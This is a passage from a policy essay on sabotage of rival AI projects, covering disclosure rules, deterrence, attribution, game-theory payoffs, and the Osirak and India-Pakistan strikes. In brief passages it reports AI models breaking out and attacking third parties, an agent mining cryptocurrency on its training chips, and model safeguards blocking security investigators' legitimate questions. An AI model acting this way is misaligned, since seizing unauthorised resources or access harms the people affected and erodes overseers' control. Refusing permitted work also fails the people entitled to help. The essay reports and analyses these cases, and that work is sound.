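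The restrictions are poor evidence for Carson's theory, because the governments had other reasons for them. Planet had said earlier limits were meant to stop adversaries from using its pictures to target allied personnel and civilians. Gulf rulers may also have worried about panic, or about their countries' reputation as safe places to do business. But the episode shows that officials can keep the details of an attack vague for months even when they can't hide the attack itself.

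### What companies have to disclose

In the United States, a listed company may have to disclose a cyberattack publicly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires a notice within four business days after the company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings, notes that this decision can come days or weeks after the company discovers the incident, although the company must decide "without unreasonable delay".

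The notice must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it need not identify the attacker. A company could report that an intruder had spoiled months of training, and the attacker could still deny responsibility.

The government can let a company postpone the notice if the attorney general finds that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company may then wait up to 30 days, followed by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances it may wait up to another 60 days, but only on national security grounds. Any longer delay needs the SEC's approval. Under Department of Justice guidelines (2023), the danger must come from the publication rather than from the attack. The company can ask for a delay, or a government agency can ask the company whether it would agree to one. A company still waiting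 for an answer has to file on time, according to the law firm Skadden (2023).

The guidelines give examples of good reasons for delay, such as protecting a confidential source or an operation that the government is about to launch against the hackers. They do not mention the fear that voters will demand retaliation. The attorney general has wide discretion and might accept that reason anyway, but an official who wanted a delay to avoid escalation would be stretching a rule written mainly for investigations and repairs. A delay could also give the government time for a hidden counterattack.

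If a company finds an intruder, spends three weeks investigating, and decides on a Monday that the damage is material, it must publicly disclose the intrusion by Friday. If the attorney general grants every delay, the public learns of it about 145 days after the discovery. In the Syrian case, American officials waited more than seven months before they judged that the pressure on Assad to retaliate had receded.

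Anthropic went public in November 2026 and now has the same duty as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If sabotage seriously delayed its next model, its managers could no longer treat the matter as private, and shareholders could sue them for misleading statements. Analysts and short sellers would also have a reason to find out why the model was late. But Anthropic itself would decide whether the sabotage was material. A very large company could reasonably conclude that the cost of one failed run was too small to matter to investors, though a long delay would be harder to dismiss.

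Other rules mostly inform officials rather than the public:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | The public |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" at a frontier AI developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
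| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident at a frontier AI developer | 72 hours | A new state office |
| The EU's NIS2 directive | A significant incident at a cloud or data-centre provider | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | National authorities |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for developers that signed it | A serious cybersecurity breach involving one of the most advanced models | Five days | The EU's AI Office |

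The reporting thresholds matter more than the deadlines. As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 counts tampering with a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Sabotage that only delays or weakens a model would probably not qualify. New York's final law aligns some key definitions with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European code is broader because a serious breach counts even if nobody gets hurt.

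California's reports are also confidential. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that the versions legislators and the governor see may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services can also pass reports to the federal government, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. So even a confidential report increases the number of people who know about an attack. SB 53 protects staff who report violations, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* interprets these to include a developer's failure to report an incident. An engineer who believed that managers were illegally hiding an attack would have some legal protection for reporting it to the authorities.

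### What AI developers have told the public

Developers have voluntarily disclosed several embarrassing incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against 30 companies and government agencies around the world. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's own platform, where staff watch for abuse. The article adds that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI abilities, and in this case a private company knew more than the government did.

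Developers' disclosures of break-ins by their own models in 2026 are better evidence of candour, because the break-ins made the developers look careless. Anthropic even reported intrusions that two of the victims had not noticed.

Hugging Face found its intruder without needing a government's help. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, Bloch describes how the company's security team used AI to connect thousands of small signals. When the team asked commercial AI models to help study the evidence, the models' safeguards blocked the questions because they resembled requests for help with hacking. The team switched to a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. Investigators who consult an outside company's model show that company what they have found.

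But all these reports concern the use of AI products to attack others, and none describes a foreign state sabotaging a developer's own training. Developers may have suffered no such attack, failed to notice one, or kept it secret. A company that reports misuse of its model also advertises that the model is powerful and its staff are vigilant, whereas reporting sabotage of its training could drive customers away. Developers' openness in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle such an attack.

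### When companies stay silent

OpenAI has kept quiet about an attack on itself before. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details about its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI. No customer data had been stolen, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they had been wrong, their mistake would have kept a foreign intelligence operation hidden from the US government.

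Companies sometimes hide breaches despite legal duties to report them. In 2016 Uber paid hackers $100,000 and hid the theft of data on 57 million people for a year. Six years after the theft, a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. The conviction gives other executives a reason to report breaches, but a case that slow would end far too late to affect a diplomatic crisis.

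A government can also ask companies to keep an attack quiet. Planet agreed to withhold its images without a legal order, and AI developers that hope for government contracts or help with security might be just as willing. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key American decisions about AI, but expects the government to take a more active role if China starts attacking AI projects. Washington might therefore gain more control over what developers say after a first attack. Such requests work best while few people know about the attack, because the government has to ask each security firm or customer that has noticed it separately.

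China's government has more control over what becomes public. Its rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident to the authorities within one hour, and most other companies within four. Officials would learn of a serious attack quickly, and they could order the company to say nothing and the press to drop the story. Tacit collusion with the attacker would therefore be easier for China than for a government that has to persuade a listed company and its lawyers to stay quiet.

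Even so, news gets out of Chinese laboratories. The sabotage at ByteDance became public through WeChat, and in March 2026 Alibaba researchers reported that an experimental AI agent had used some of its training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Neither case involved a foreign attack, so the state had little reason to suppress the news. Big Chinese developers also have foreign investors. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, where shareholders expect an explanation for a serious setback even if Beijing wants it kept secret.

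### Attacks that could stay secret

Interference is easiest to hide when engineers mistake it for ordinary faults and the delays it causes are too short to make investors or customers ask questions.

Even if engineers discover the sabotage, it could stay secret at an unlisted company or a government laboratory where only a few dozen people know and officials ask them to keep quiet. A listed company could also stay silent if it judged the damage immaterial to investors, or delay disclosure for some months if the attorney general allowed it. The secret would be much harder to keep if the investigation spread to outside security firms, insurers and other developers checking their own systems.

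An attacker who shuts down a commercial site can't hide the outage but might be able to hide its cause. AWS's story about "objects" lasted 36 hours during a war in which people could see drones and missiles overhead. In peacetime, people might believe for months that a fire or a power failure was an accident, especially if it had stopped only the developer's own training run. Drone and missile strikes in a populated area can't be passed off as accidents, because too many people see them. The two governments could at most agree to be vague about how much computing power the victim had lost.

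## The trade-off between deterring a rival and avoiding escalation

Deterrence depends on what the rival expects, but hidden sabotage works best when nobody suspects it. If Beijing doesn't know that Washington would sabotage a Chinese bid for superintelligence, the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to hold back, however skilled the American saboteurs are.

Hendrycks and colleagues want every side to know that states are ready to sabotage AI projects, but they also want cyberattacks that leave few signs. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that states may give up pursuing AI supremacy if they expect pre-emptive sabotage, and that the United States "must make clear" where it stands on destabilising projects.

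A government can deter a rival and avoid escalation at the same time by announcing that it would sabotage a project without saying when or how. But the announcement makes later sabotage harder to hide. Engineers who have heard the threat will look for intruders when a training run disappoints, and their public will already suspect the government that made it. The threat also makes it harder to discourage the rival's scientists, as Stuxnet's planners hoped to do.

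### Showing the capability and hiding its use

One compromise is for a state to show a rival what it can do while hiding whether it is doing it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied the choice between revealing and hiding secret military capabilities. Revealing a capability may impress a rival, but it also shows the rival what to defend against. In their account, the choice depends on how easily the rival could counter the capability once it knew about it, and on whether the state has other ways to do the same job.

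By that reasoning, states should reveal their missiles and hide their computer intrusions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground can take three to five times as long as building a normal one. An owner who learns of a missile threat therefore can't do much about it. But a developer that learns how intruders got into its network may be able to shut them out within weeks. The threats that still work once revealed are mostly the ones most likely to start a war if carried out.

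A state could instead rely on its reputation for hacking to deter a rival. After Stuxnet and the break-ins by AI models in 2026, every government knows that intruders can get into guarded systems, though not how they would do it next time. Beijing can infer from this that American sabotage is possible, but it can infer little about whether Washington would use sabotage over AI or what would provoke it.

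### Telling leaders but not the public

Audience costs are supposed to make public threats more believable. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that covert action can also send a believable message. It uses resources and risks exposure and a hostile response, so a government that was bluffing would have reason to avoid it. The rival's leaders learn of it from their intelligence services without their public finding out. Covert action is therefore attractive to a state that wants to deter a rival without stirring up hawks.

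The best recent test of this trade-off is Volt Typhoon, a campaign of intrusions into American infrastructure that the US government blames on China. Microsoft and several governments exposed it in May 2023. US agencies later said the hackers had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. A Chinese government agency published reports claiming that the United States had made it up.

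In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had been less categorical in private. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a senior cyber official from China's foreign ministry linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. His remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and as a warning about Taiwan.

If the report is accurate, the Geneva meeting supports Carson and Yarhi-Milo's claim that a government can, without admitting anything in public, send a threat that the other side's officials understand. The hint also showed the Americans which policy China objected to, something the intrusions alone had not done.

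The case is much weaker evidence that such threats deter. No known change in American policy towards Taiwan followed, and outsiders probably could not tell if the warning had made officials more cautious. China also lost some of its access because the Americans found it. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the hackers used to hide their activity. Green and Long describe this kind of loss, although here the victim revealed the capability and the owner only hinted at it afterwards.

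The conversation leaked to a newspaper within four months, soon after a new American administration took office. The leak caused little public demand for retaliation, perhaps because Americans had been reading about Volt Typhoon for two years and nothing had yet broken down. A leaked hint that China was already ruining American training runs might have caused more anger.

Private warnings about AI would be easier to send if officials met regularly. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders ordered a channel for talks on AI after they met in May 2026. An official could use such a channel to say which activities his government would not tolerate, without first carrying out an attack. He would still have to convince the other side that his government could carry out the threat, and any proof might help it repair its defences.

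### Climbing the ladder slowly

Delaney suggests that minor early attacks can reveal red lines. If so, they could also counter the suspicion that China is bluffing. He notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little, so Americans may discount another one until something happens. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise treat early escalation as a way to send a message only when other communication has failed.

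For an attack to deter, the victim has to read the message correctly, and rivals often don't. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise between Chinese and American participants. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If teams that were at least trying to communicate could misunderstand each other this badly, engineers who find a corrupted file are unlikely to work out that a foreign government objects to their research methods.

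A saboteur could make the message clearer by stopping a training run in an obvious way and privately telling the other government why. This would be a private version of an overt cyberattack, and it would give up the main protection of covert degradation because the victim's leaders would know whom to blame. Escalating slowly also gives the victim time to move its work and repair its defences between attacks.

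A rival can also expand its AI program gradually. Delaney thinks the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs in small steps, so that China never saw a sudden increase that called for a response. An attacker that waited for a clear provocation might wait too long, but an attack over a small increase would look unprovoked.

### Retaliating without knowing who did it

The victim also wants to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, and a covert attack weakens that threat. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky model this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). Several states each decide whether to attack a defender, which wants to retaliate only against the guilty state but has imperfect evidence. The defender may miss an attack, detect one that never happened or suspect the wrong state.

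When attacks are hard to attribute, one state's aggression encourages the others. Suppose two states attack a country's AI projects equally often and leave no useful clues. After each attack, the victim should think each state is 50 per cent likely to be responsible. If the first state triples its attacks, the chance that the second was behind any particular one falls to 25 per cent. The second state then has less to fear from retaliation, so it has more reason to attack.

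Misattribution matters even in a race between two powers. Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. If Washington already suspects China of most attacks, Russia can attack more safely, and China may suffer for an attack it didn't carry out.

Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, and so does reducing false alarms, which in AI training would mean getting better at recognising ordinary faults. But Baliga and his co-authors show that some improvements backfire, such as seeking too much certainty. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is at least 70 per cent sure who attacked it, and it is now 75 per cent sure that a rival did. It would retaliate now, but if it first waits for an investigation that is equally likely to prove the rival's guilt or leave the government only 50 per cent sure, it will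 hold back half the time. A guilty rival's chance of facing retaliation then falls from 100 per cent to about 67 per cent.

The same investigation protects an innocent rival completely, whereas acting at once would carry a 25 per cent chance of hitting the wrong country. A government mainly worried about starting a war by mistake might accept weaker deterrence in exchange for that protection. In the model, a defender also deters better if it can commit in advance to a policy on retaliation, but the best policy is not always to retaliate more after every kind of evidence. A blanket promise to punish any sabotage of AI would therefore be a poor policy, since much of the evidence would be weak.

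### Would the threat stop an AI project?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to some of these worries that MAIM does not need attribution. They argue that sabotage under MAIM is pre-emption rather than punishment, so the prospect of losing the project deters a developer whoever is responsible. This is partly right, because a government that expects most of its training runs to fail has a reason to spend its money elsewhere even if it can't name the saboteur. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want threats of sabotage to steer rivals away from especially dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems do AI research without people. Anonymous sabotage can't do that unless the developer can tell which of its methods provoked it.

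A more basic criticism is that sabotage may be too small a penalty to deter a rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state which halts its program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that carries on and suffers it. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly doubted that sabotage would harm a determined rival enough to stop it.

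A state is easier to deter if sabotage would leave it much worse off than giving up its AI project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values finishing the project at 100 and giving it up at 0, and that successful sabotage would leave it at −10 because of the wasted money. It should press on unless the chance of successful sabotage is above about 91 per cent. If sabotage would leave it at −100, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. But to impose a loss that large, the saboteur would have to threaten much more than the AI project, which would mean going to the top of the escalation ladder. Covert interference that delays a project by a month or so adds hardly any penalty.

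Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM imposes a security burden on the rival even if it races on, and that the rival would reveal hostile intentions by refusing both transparency and negotiation. This answer is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival and learn about it, but it gives up part of the claim that MAIM deters. They still think that in practice no state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

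Rehman and colleagues also doubted that anyone would believe the threat. Michael Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, pointing out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong if the aim is to end a national AI program, but weaker if it is to stop one frontier training run that depends on a few buildings.

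Knowing when to act is also a problem. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres may be poor guides to how close a rival is to superintelligence. New algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much and would be harder for foreign spies to see. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 surprised senior American officials by how little it had cost to develop.

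Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage then starts a needless conflict. If spies miss a real breakthrough, the rival may win before anyone responds. Arnold also expects states to try to avoid sabotage by spreading false information that makes their projects look less advanced. When each side fears that the other is about to attack on bad information, each has a reason to attack first, and Mazarr and his colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

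Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments would be afraid even without a written doctrine. But a government with sabotage plans ready can attack within days of a false alarm, while one without them might only increase its own spending. The best remedy Hendrycks and Khoja offer is more transparency, including inspections by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets, though Hendrycks and colleagues describe such inspections as speculative.

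The two sides disagree less about red lines than they seem to. Abecassis wants a threshold that would leave rivals time to act, and Mazarr finds no obvious one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to very destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots flying near NATO countries, who can't know exactly what would get them shot down. But a blackout or an aircraft over a border is easy to see, whereas two governments could agree on a rule about AI research and still disagree about whether a laboratory had broken it.

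Mazarr would rather have the United States promise not to attack Chinese AI pre-emptively and make its own AI industry hard to disable. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace rested on both sides' ability to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas under MAIM each side constantly threatens to attack first. Frelinger and Mueller also favor deterrence through resilience.

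Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Delaney advises readers who favour MAIM to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and won't need to use missiles. Some of Mazarr's measures, such as hiding and dispersing AI facilities, would also worsen the problem Arnold describes, because a rival that can't see a project may assume the worst about it.

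Delaney's estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working, and imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would feel threatened and attack but the United States would not back down. He treats these three steps as largely independent, while noting that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. If an American threat to retaliate cut both the chance of a Chinese attack and the chance of the United States backing down from 60 to 40 per cent, MAIM's chance of working would fall from 25 to about 11 per cent.

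### What the game models add

The threat of sabotage might restrain two governments, or it might lead them to sabotage each other. In Root's single-round game, both sides choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. He then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds and possible pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because the prospect of meeting again often helps players cooperate.

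Cooperation becomes possible only once he adds dangers that both sides share. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they conclude that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

Such disagreements can come from fairly small changes in the payoffs, as a simpler game with invented numbers shows. Two states that both hold back get 3 each. A state that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim 0, and if both sabotage, each gets 1. Each state therefore does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. If any sabotage also makes developers rush and cut their safety tests, which lowers each state's payoff by 2, a lone saboteur gets 2. That is less than the 3 it would get by holding back, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

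Mutual sabotage is also stable, because a state that stops alone sees its payoff fall from −1 to −2. Shared danger makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. Covert sabotage is a particular problem because a run of ordinary hardware faults could convince a state that its rival has stopped holding back.

### Nine hidden attacks or one open one

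A government that doubts its threats will work may compare the risks of actually attacking. In this example all the probabilities are invented. Suppose a covert attack has a 60 per cent chance of exposure. If the public learns of it, the chance of serious escalation is 20 per cent. If the public doesn't, the chance is 2 per cent, because the victim's leaders may retaliate anyway. The overall risk is

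0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.128, or 12.8 per cent.

An open strike on a data centre has a 50 per cent chance of causing serious escalation. On these numbers, one covert attack is about a quarter as dangerous as one open strike.

But the two attacks don't delay the rival equally. Suppose the covert attack delays it by 1.3 months, as in the earlier delay model, and the strike delays it by 12. The attacker needs about nine covert attacks to get nearly the same delay. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one leads to escalation is 1 − 0.872⁹, or about 71 per cent, which makes the covert campaign more dangerous than the strike.

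The result depends heavily on some of the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Risk per covert attack | Covert attacks needed | Risk of the covert campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 12.8% | 9 | 71% |
| Chance of exposure is 30%, not 60% | 7.4% | 9 | 50% |
| Exposed attacks escalate 10% of the time, not 20% | 6.8% | 9 | 47% |
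| Unexposed attacks escalate 10% of the time, not 2% | 16% | 9 | 79% |
| Each covert attack buys 3 months, not 1.3 | 12.8% | 4 | 42% |
| The open strike buys 6 months, not 12 | 12.8% | 5 | 50% |

Halving the chance of exposure makes the covert campaign as risky as the strike, and more effective covert attacks make the campaign safer. The length of the delay from the strike matters just as much, and it may be closer to six months than twelve if the developer has copies of its work and a spare site.

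The assumption of independence is also doubtful. After the first exposure, the victim would search its other projects and might find several intrusions at once. Its leaders might forgive one operation but not a fifth. If the attacker stopped at the first exposure, the risk of escalation would fall to about 21 per cent, but the campaign would end after one or two attacks on average and gain only about two months.

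Time is another constraint, because the figure of 1.3 months per attack assumes that the rival's project has a year left. Nine attacks could all begin that early only if they ran at the same time, and attacks on the same project would overlap and probably delay it by less than nine times 1.3 months in total. With only two months left, each attack would delay the project by about half a month, and no government could fit in enough attacks to match a strike.

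The calculation also treats every escalation as equally bad. A conflict that begins with hidden tampering may stop at expelled diplomats and a retaliatory cyberattack, whereas one that begins with missiles starts at a much higher level of violence. If escalation after an open strike did twice as much harm on average as escalation after hidden tampering, the strike would again be the worse choice, even though it is less likely to lead to escalation.

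The 50 per cent figure for the open strike is the least certain number. The covert campaign is riskier only if the true figure is below 71 per cent. Iraq's restraint after the bombing of Osirak might suggest a low figure, but Iraq had far less power to retaliate than China or the United States has today.

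## When acknowledged force may be easier to control

A 50 per cent chance that an open strike leads to serious escalation may be too high, because an attacker that takes responsibility can do things that a hidden one can't. The argument for acknowledged force has four premises:

1. The attacker can say what it has hit and where it will stop, and the victim will believe it.
2. The attacker can offer terms, so the victim knows how to avoid another attack.
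3. The attacker can defend the strike in law, which may make other governments less hostile.
4. The victim doesn't have to guess who struck or what comes next, so it is less likely to hit the wrong country or prepare for an attack that isn't coming.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

Israel tried secret methods before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, according to former State Department official Bennett Ramberg in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. When France refused to cancel the sale of the reactor, Israel turned to sabotage and assassination. Explosions in April 1979 shook the French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment, and assassins killed three scientists working on the project, but Iraq continued with it.

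On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor just outside Baghdad. Kroeger (1981), in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*, reported that almost 24 hours passed before the Israeli public heard about the raid. Iraq admitted the raid only after Israel had announced it, according to a BBC account reprinted in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*.

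Israel sent its announcement to the United Nations, which circulated it as *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). The government said that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel. It said it had attacked before the reactor started up, in July or September, because bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. It also said that it had chosen a Sunday so that the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be away, and that none of them had been harmed. That last claim was wrong. Kroeger reported within a week that, by Israel's own account, the dead included a French technician. A government that acknowledges an attack within a day may make such mistakes because it may not yet know who was killed.

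Israel's conduct fitted a limited aim, since its pilots left a nearby research reactor intact and did not return to bomb other sites. Its statements were less reassuring, because the government vowed never to let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction and offered Iraq no terms.

The announcement settled who was responsible. Iraqi leaders might otherwise have blamed Iran, which was at war with Iraq and whose aircraft had attacked the same nuclear complex in September 1980. But the announcement also took away any chance Iraq had of hiding the raid.

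Iraq did not retaliate for the Osiraq raid. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2005), a study by an American fighter pilot, describes Iraq as deep in its war with Iran and in need of American aid. Iraq worked with the United States on the wording of the UN resolution about the raid and passed up a chance to seek Israel's expulsion. The war and the need for aid explain its restraint better than anything Israel said. Syria didn't retaliate either after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007 without acknowledging the strike.

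Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was inefficient, but within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

Ford estimates that the raid gained Israel at least five to ten years. This fits Braut-Hegghammer's dates, but it assumes that Osirak would have led to a bomb. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq meant the reactor to provide know-how rather than plutonium for weapons. French staff and international inspectors would also have been watching it, and Ramberg thinks the bombing freed Saddam Hussein from them. Israel avoided a war in 1981, but the raid may have led Iraq to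 replace a program that outsiders could inspect with a hidden one.

### What self-defence requires

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with an exception in Article 51 for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses it must report to the Council immediately, and its force must be necessary and proportionate. Many governments accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept force against a danger that is years away.

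A covert attacker can't publicly invoke Article 51, because reporting the attack would reveal who carried it out. Failing to report the attack can also count against the attacker later. In its 1986 ruling on American attacks on Nicaragua, many of them covert, the International Court of Justice said that a failure to report could be one sign that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

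A state that attacks openly can argue that its attack was legal and still fail to persuade other states. According to the United Nations record of the Security Council debate on the Osirak raid, Israel's representative claimed self-defence. Another speaker called this misleading because Israel had not faced an imminent attack. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

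The resolution also recognised Iraq's right to redress for damage "responsibility for which has been acknowledged by Israel". If Israel had denied the raid, Iraq would first have had to prove who did it. Admitting an attack therefore exposes the attacker to claims for compensation, though the Council imposed no penalty on Israel.

Even so, the condemnation may have helped to keep the conflict small. Iraq could show its public that the whole Council had taken its side, which gave it a way to respond without military force. A state that doesn't know who attacked it can't ask the Council to condemn the attacker.

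### India's announced raids on Pakistan

India announced attacks on Pakistani or Pakistani-held territory in 2016 and 2019, and Pakistan responded in opposite ways. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, these cases resemble an attack on a Chinese or American data centre more than Osirak does.

On the night of 28 September 2016, Indian special forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, to attack militants' camps. The Indian army then announced that it had carried out "surgical strikes", that they were over and that it had no plans for more. The Stimson Center's *Three Years After Balakot* recounts that Pakistan's military denied the operation had taken place, and so had no need to respond. *Indian Surgical Strike* (2020), an article in a Pakistani journal, praises this as restraint that protected nuclear stability. It also says that India never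 produced plausible evidence for its claim to have killed 70 to 75 militants.

Tacit collusion requires both governments to keep quiet, but in 2016 India boasted about its raid and only Pakistan tried to conceal it. Indian leaders could tell voters that they had acted, while Pakistani leaders could tell theirs that nothing much had happened. Pakistan could deny the raid because it took place at night near a heavily guarded border, which left outsiders little to see.

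In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian police in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Prime Minister Narendra Modi publicly promised "a fitting response" (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called one of the group's camps near Balakot, inside Pakistan. It was India's first air strike on Pakistani soil since the 1971 war between the two countries. India's foreign secretary called the strike a "non-military preemptive action" and said planners had picked the target to avoid civilian casualties.

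Pakistan struck back the next day and publicly acknowledged it. Its foreign ministry copied the form of India's statement, saying that Pakistan had chosen non-military targets and did not want to escalate but was ready to if India forced it. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. It returned him after about two days, some quiet international mediation helped end the crisis, and both governments claimed victory.

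India acknowledged both attacks and presented both as limited, so acknowledgement can't explain why the ground raid led to a Pakistani denial and the bombing to an air battle. The outcomes differed because Pakistan chose to respond differently, though the attacks were not equally serious. Bombing undisputed Pakistani territory was graver than a ground raid across a disputed line, and harder to deny.

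The 2019 crisis is fair evidence that two nuclear powers can openly attack each other and then stop. The Stimson Center reads the two governments' statements as clear signs that neither wanted to escalate much further. But the pilot's survival was lucky. If he had died, Pakistan could not have sent him home, and Modi would have faced a much angrier public.

### What the attacker pays for speaking

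Public promises make it harder to hold back. After promising "a fitting response", Modi would have found it difficult to do nothing. Israel's 1981 vow became known as the Begin Doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin, and later governments have had to decide whether to keep it. Ramberg warns that a state that bombs a nuclear program must be prepared to do it again, perhaps several times.

An attacker's leaders may also have reasons to boast, even when a sober statement would make it easier for the victim to hold back. Begin was facing an election in June 1981, and Ford cites a poll showing Begin's approval rising by five per cent in the week of the raid. Time's *Attack* quotes him telling journalists that "Israel has nothing to apologize for". At the Security Council, the speaker who rejected Israel's legal case accused it of "reveling publicly" in the attack. Iraq was too weak to answer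 this humiliation by force, but a stronger victim might retaliate.

Allies find it harder to overlook an attack that the attacker has announced. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Foreign Ministry Statement on Suspension of Delivery of U.S. Aircraft* (1981) records that Washington condemned the raid, found that Israel had broken American arms-export law and suspended a delivery of aircraft, which according to Ford consisted of four F-16s. Egypt cancelled joint talks on trade and farming, days after its president had met Begin. Ford judges that none of this did lasting damage. Pressure from the attacker's allies can even reassure the victim, since it makes a second strike less likely.

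Precedent may be the largest drawback, because its effects build up over several crises. Ramberg writes that people came to see Osirak as proof that force could stop a nuclear program "without harmful repercussions for the attacker". Israel later bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. South Asian Voices' *India-Pakistan deterrence* suggests that Pakistan's mild reaction in 2016 encouraged India to strike harder in 2019.

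An attacker's statement of limits can help to end one crisis and still make the next one more likely. After the 2019 crisis, India and Pakistan each believed that they could control escalation, India because of its stronger conventional forces and Pakistan because of its nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's 2022 analysis called fears of a swift escalation overblown, though it warned that public opinion could make one more likely. In May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites and again said that it had kept the attack limited and avoided military targets. This time the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft.

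### An announced strike on a data centre

Suppose the United States destroyed a data centre in China, announced it at once, named the training run it wanted to stop and promised to do nothing more. China's leaders would have to decide whether to believe the promise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the victim's leaders at first see a 50 per cent chance that the strike is the start of a wider attack. An attacker with limited aims would promise to go no further 90 per cent of the time, while one with wider aims would do so 30 per cent of the time, to catch its victim off guard. After hearing the promise, the leaders should lower their estimate of the chance of a wider attack to 25 per cent. If they would retaliate only above 40 per cent, the promise has prevented retaliation.

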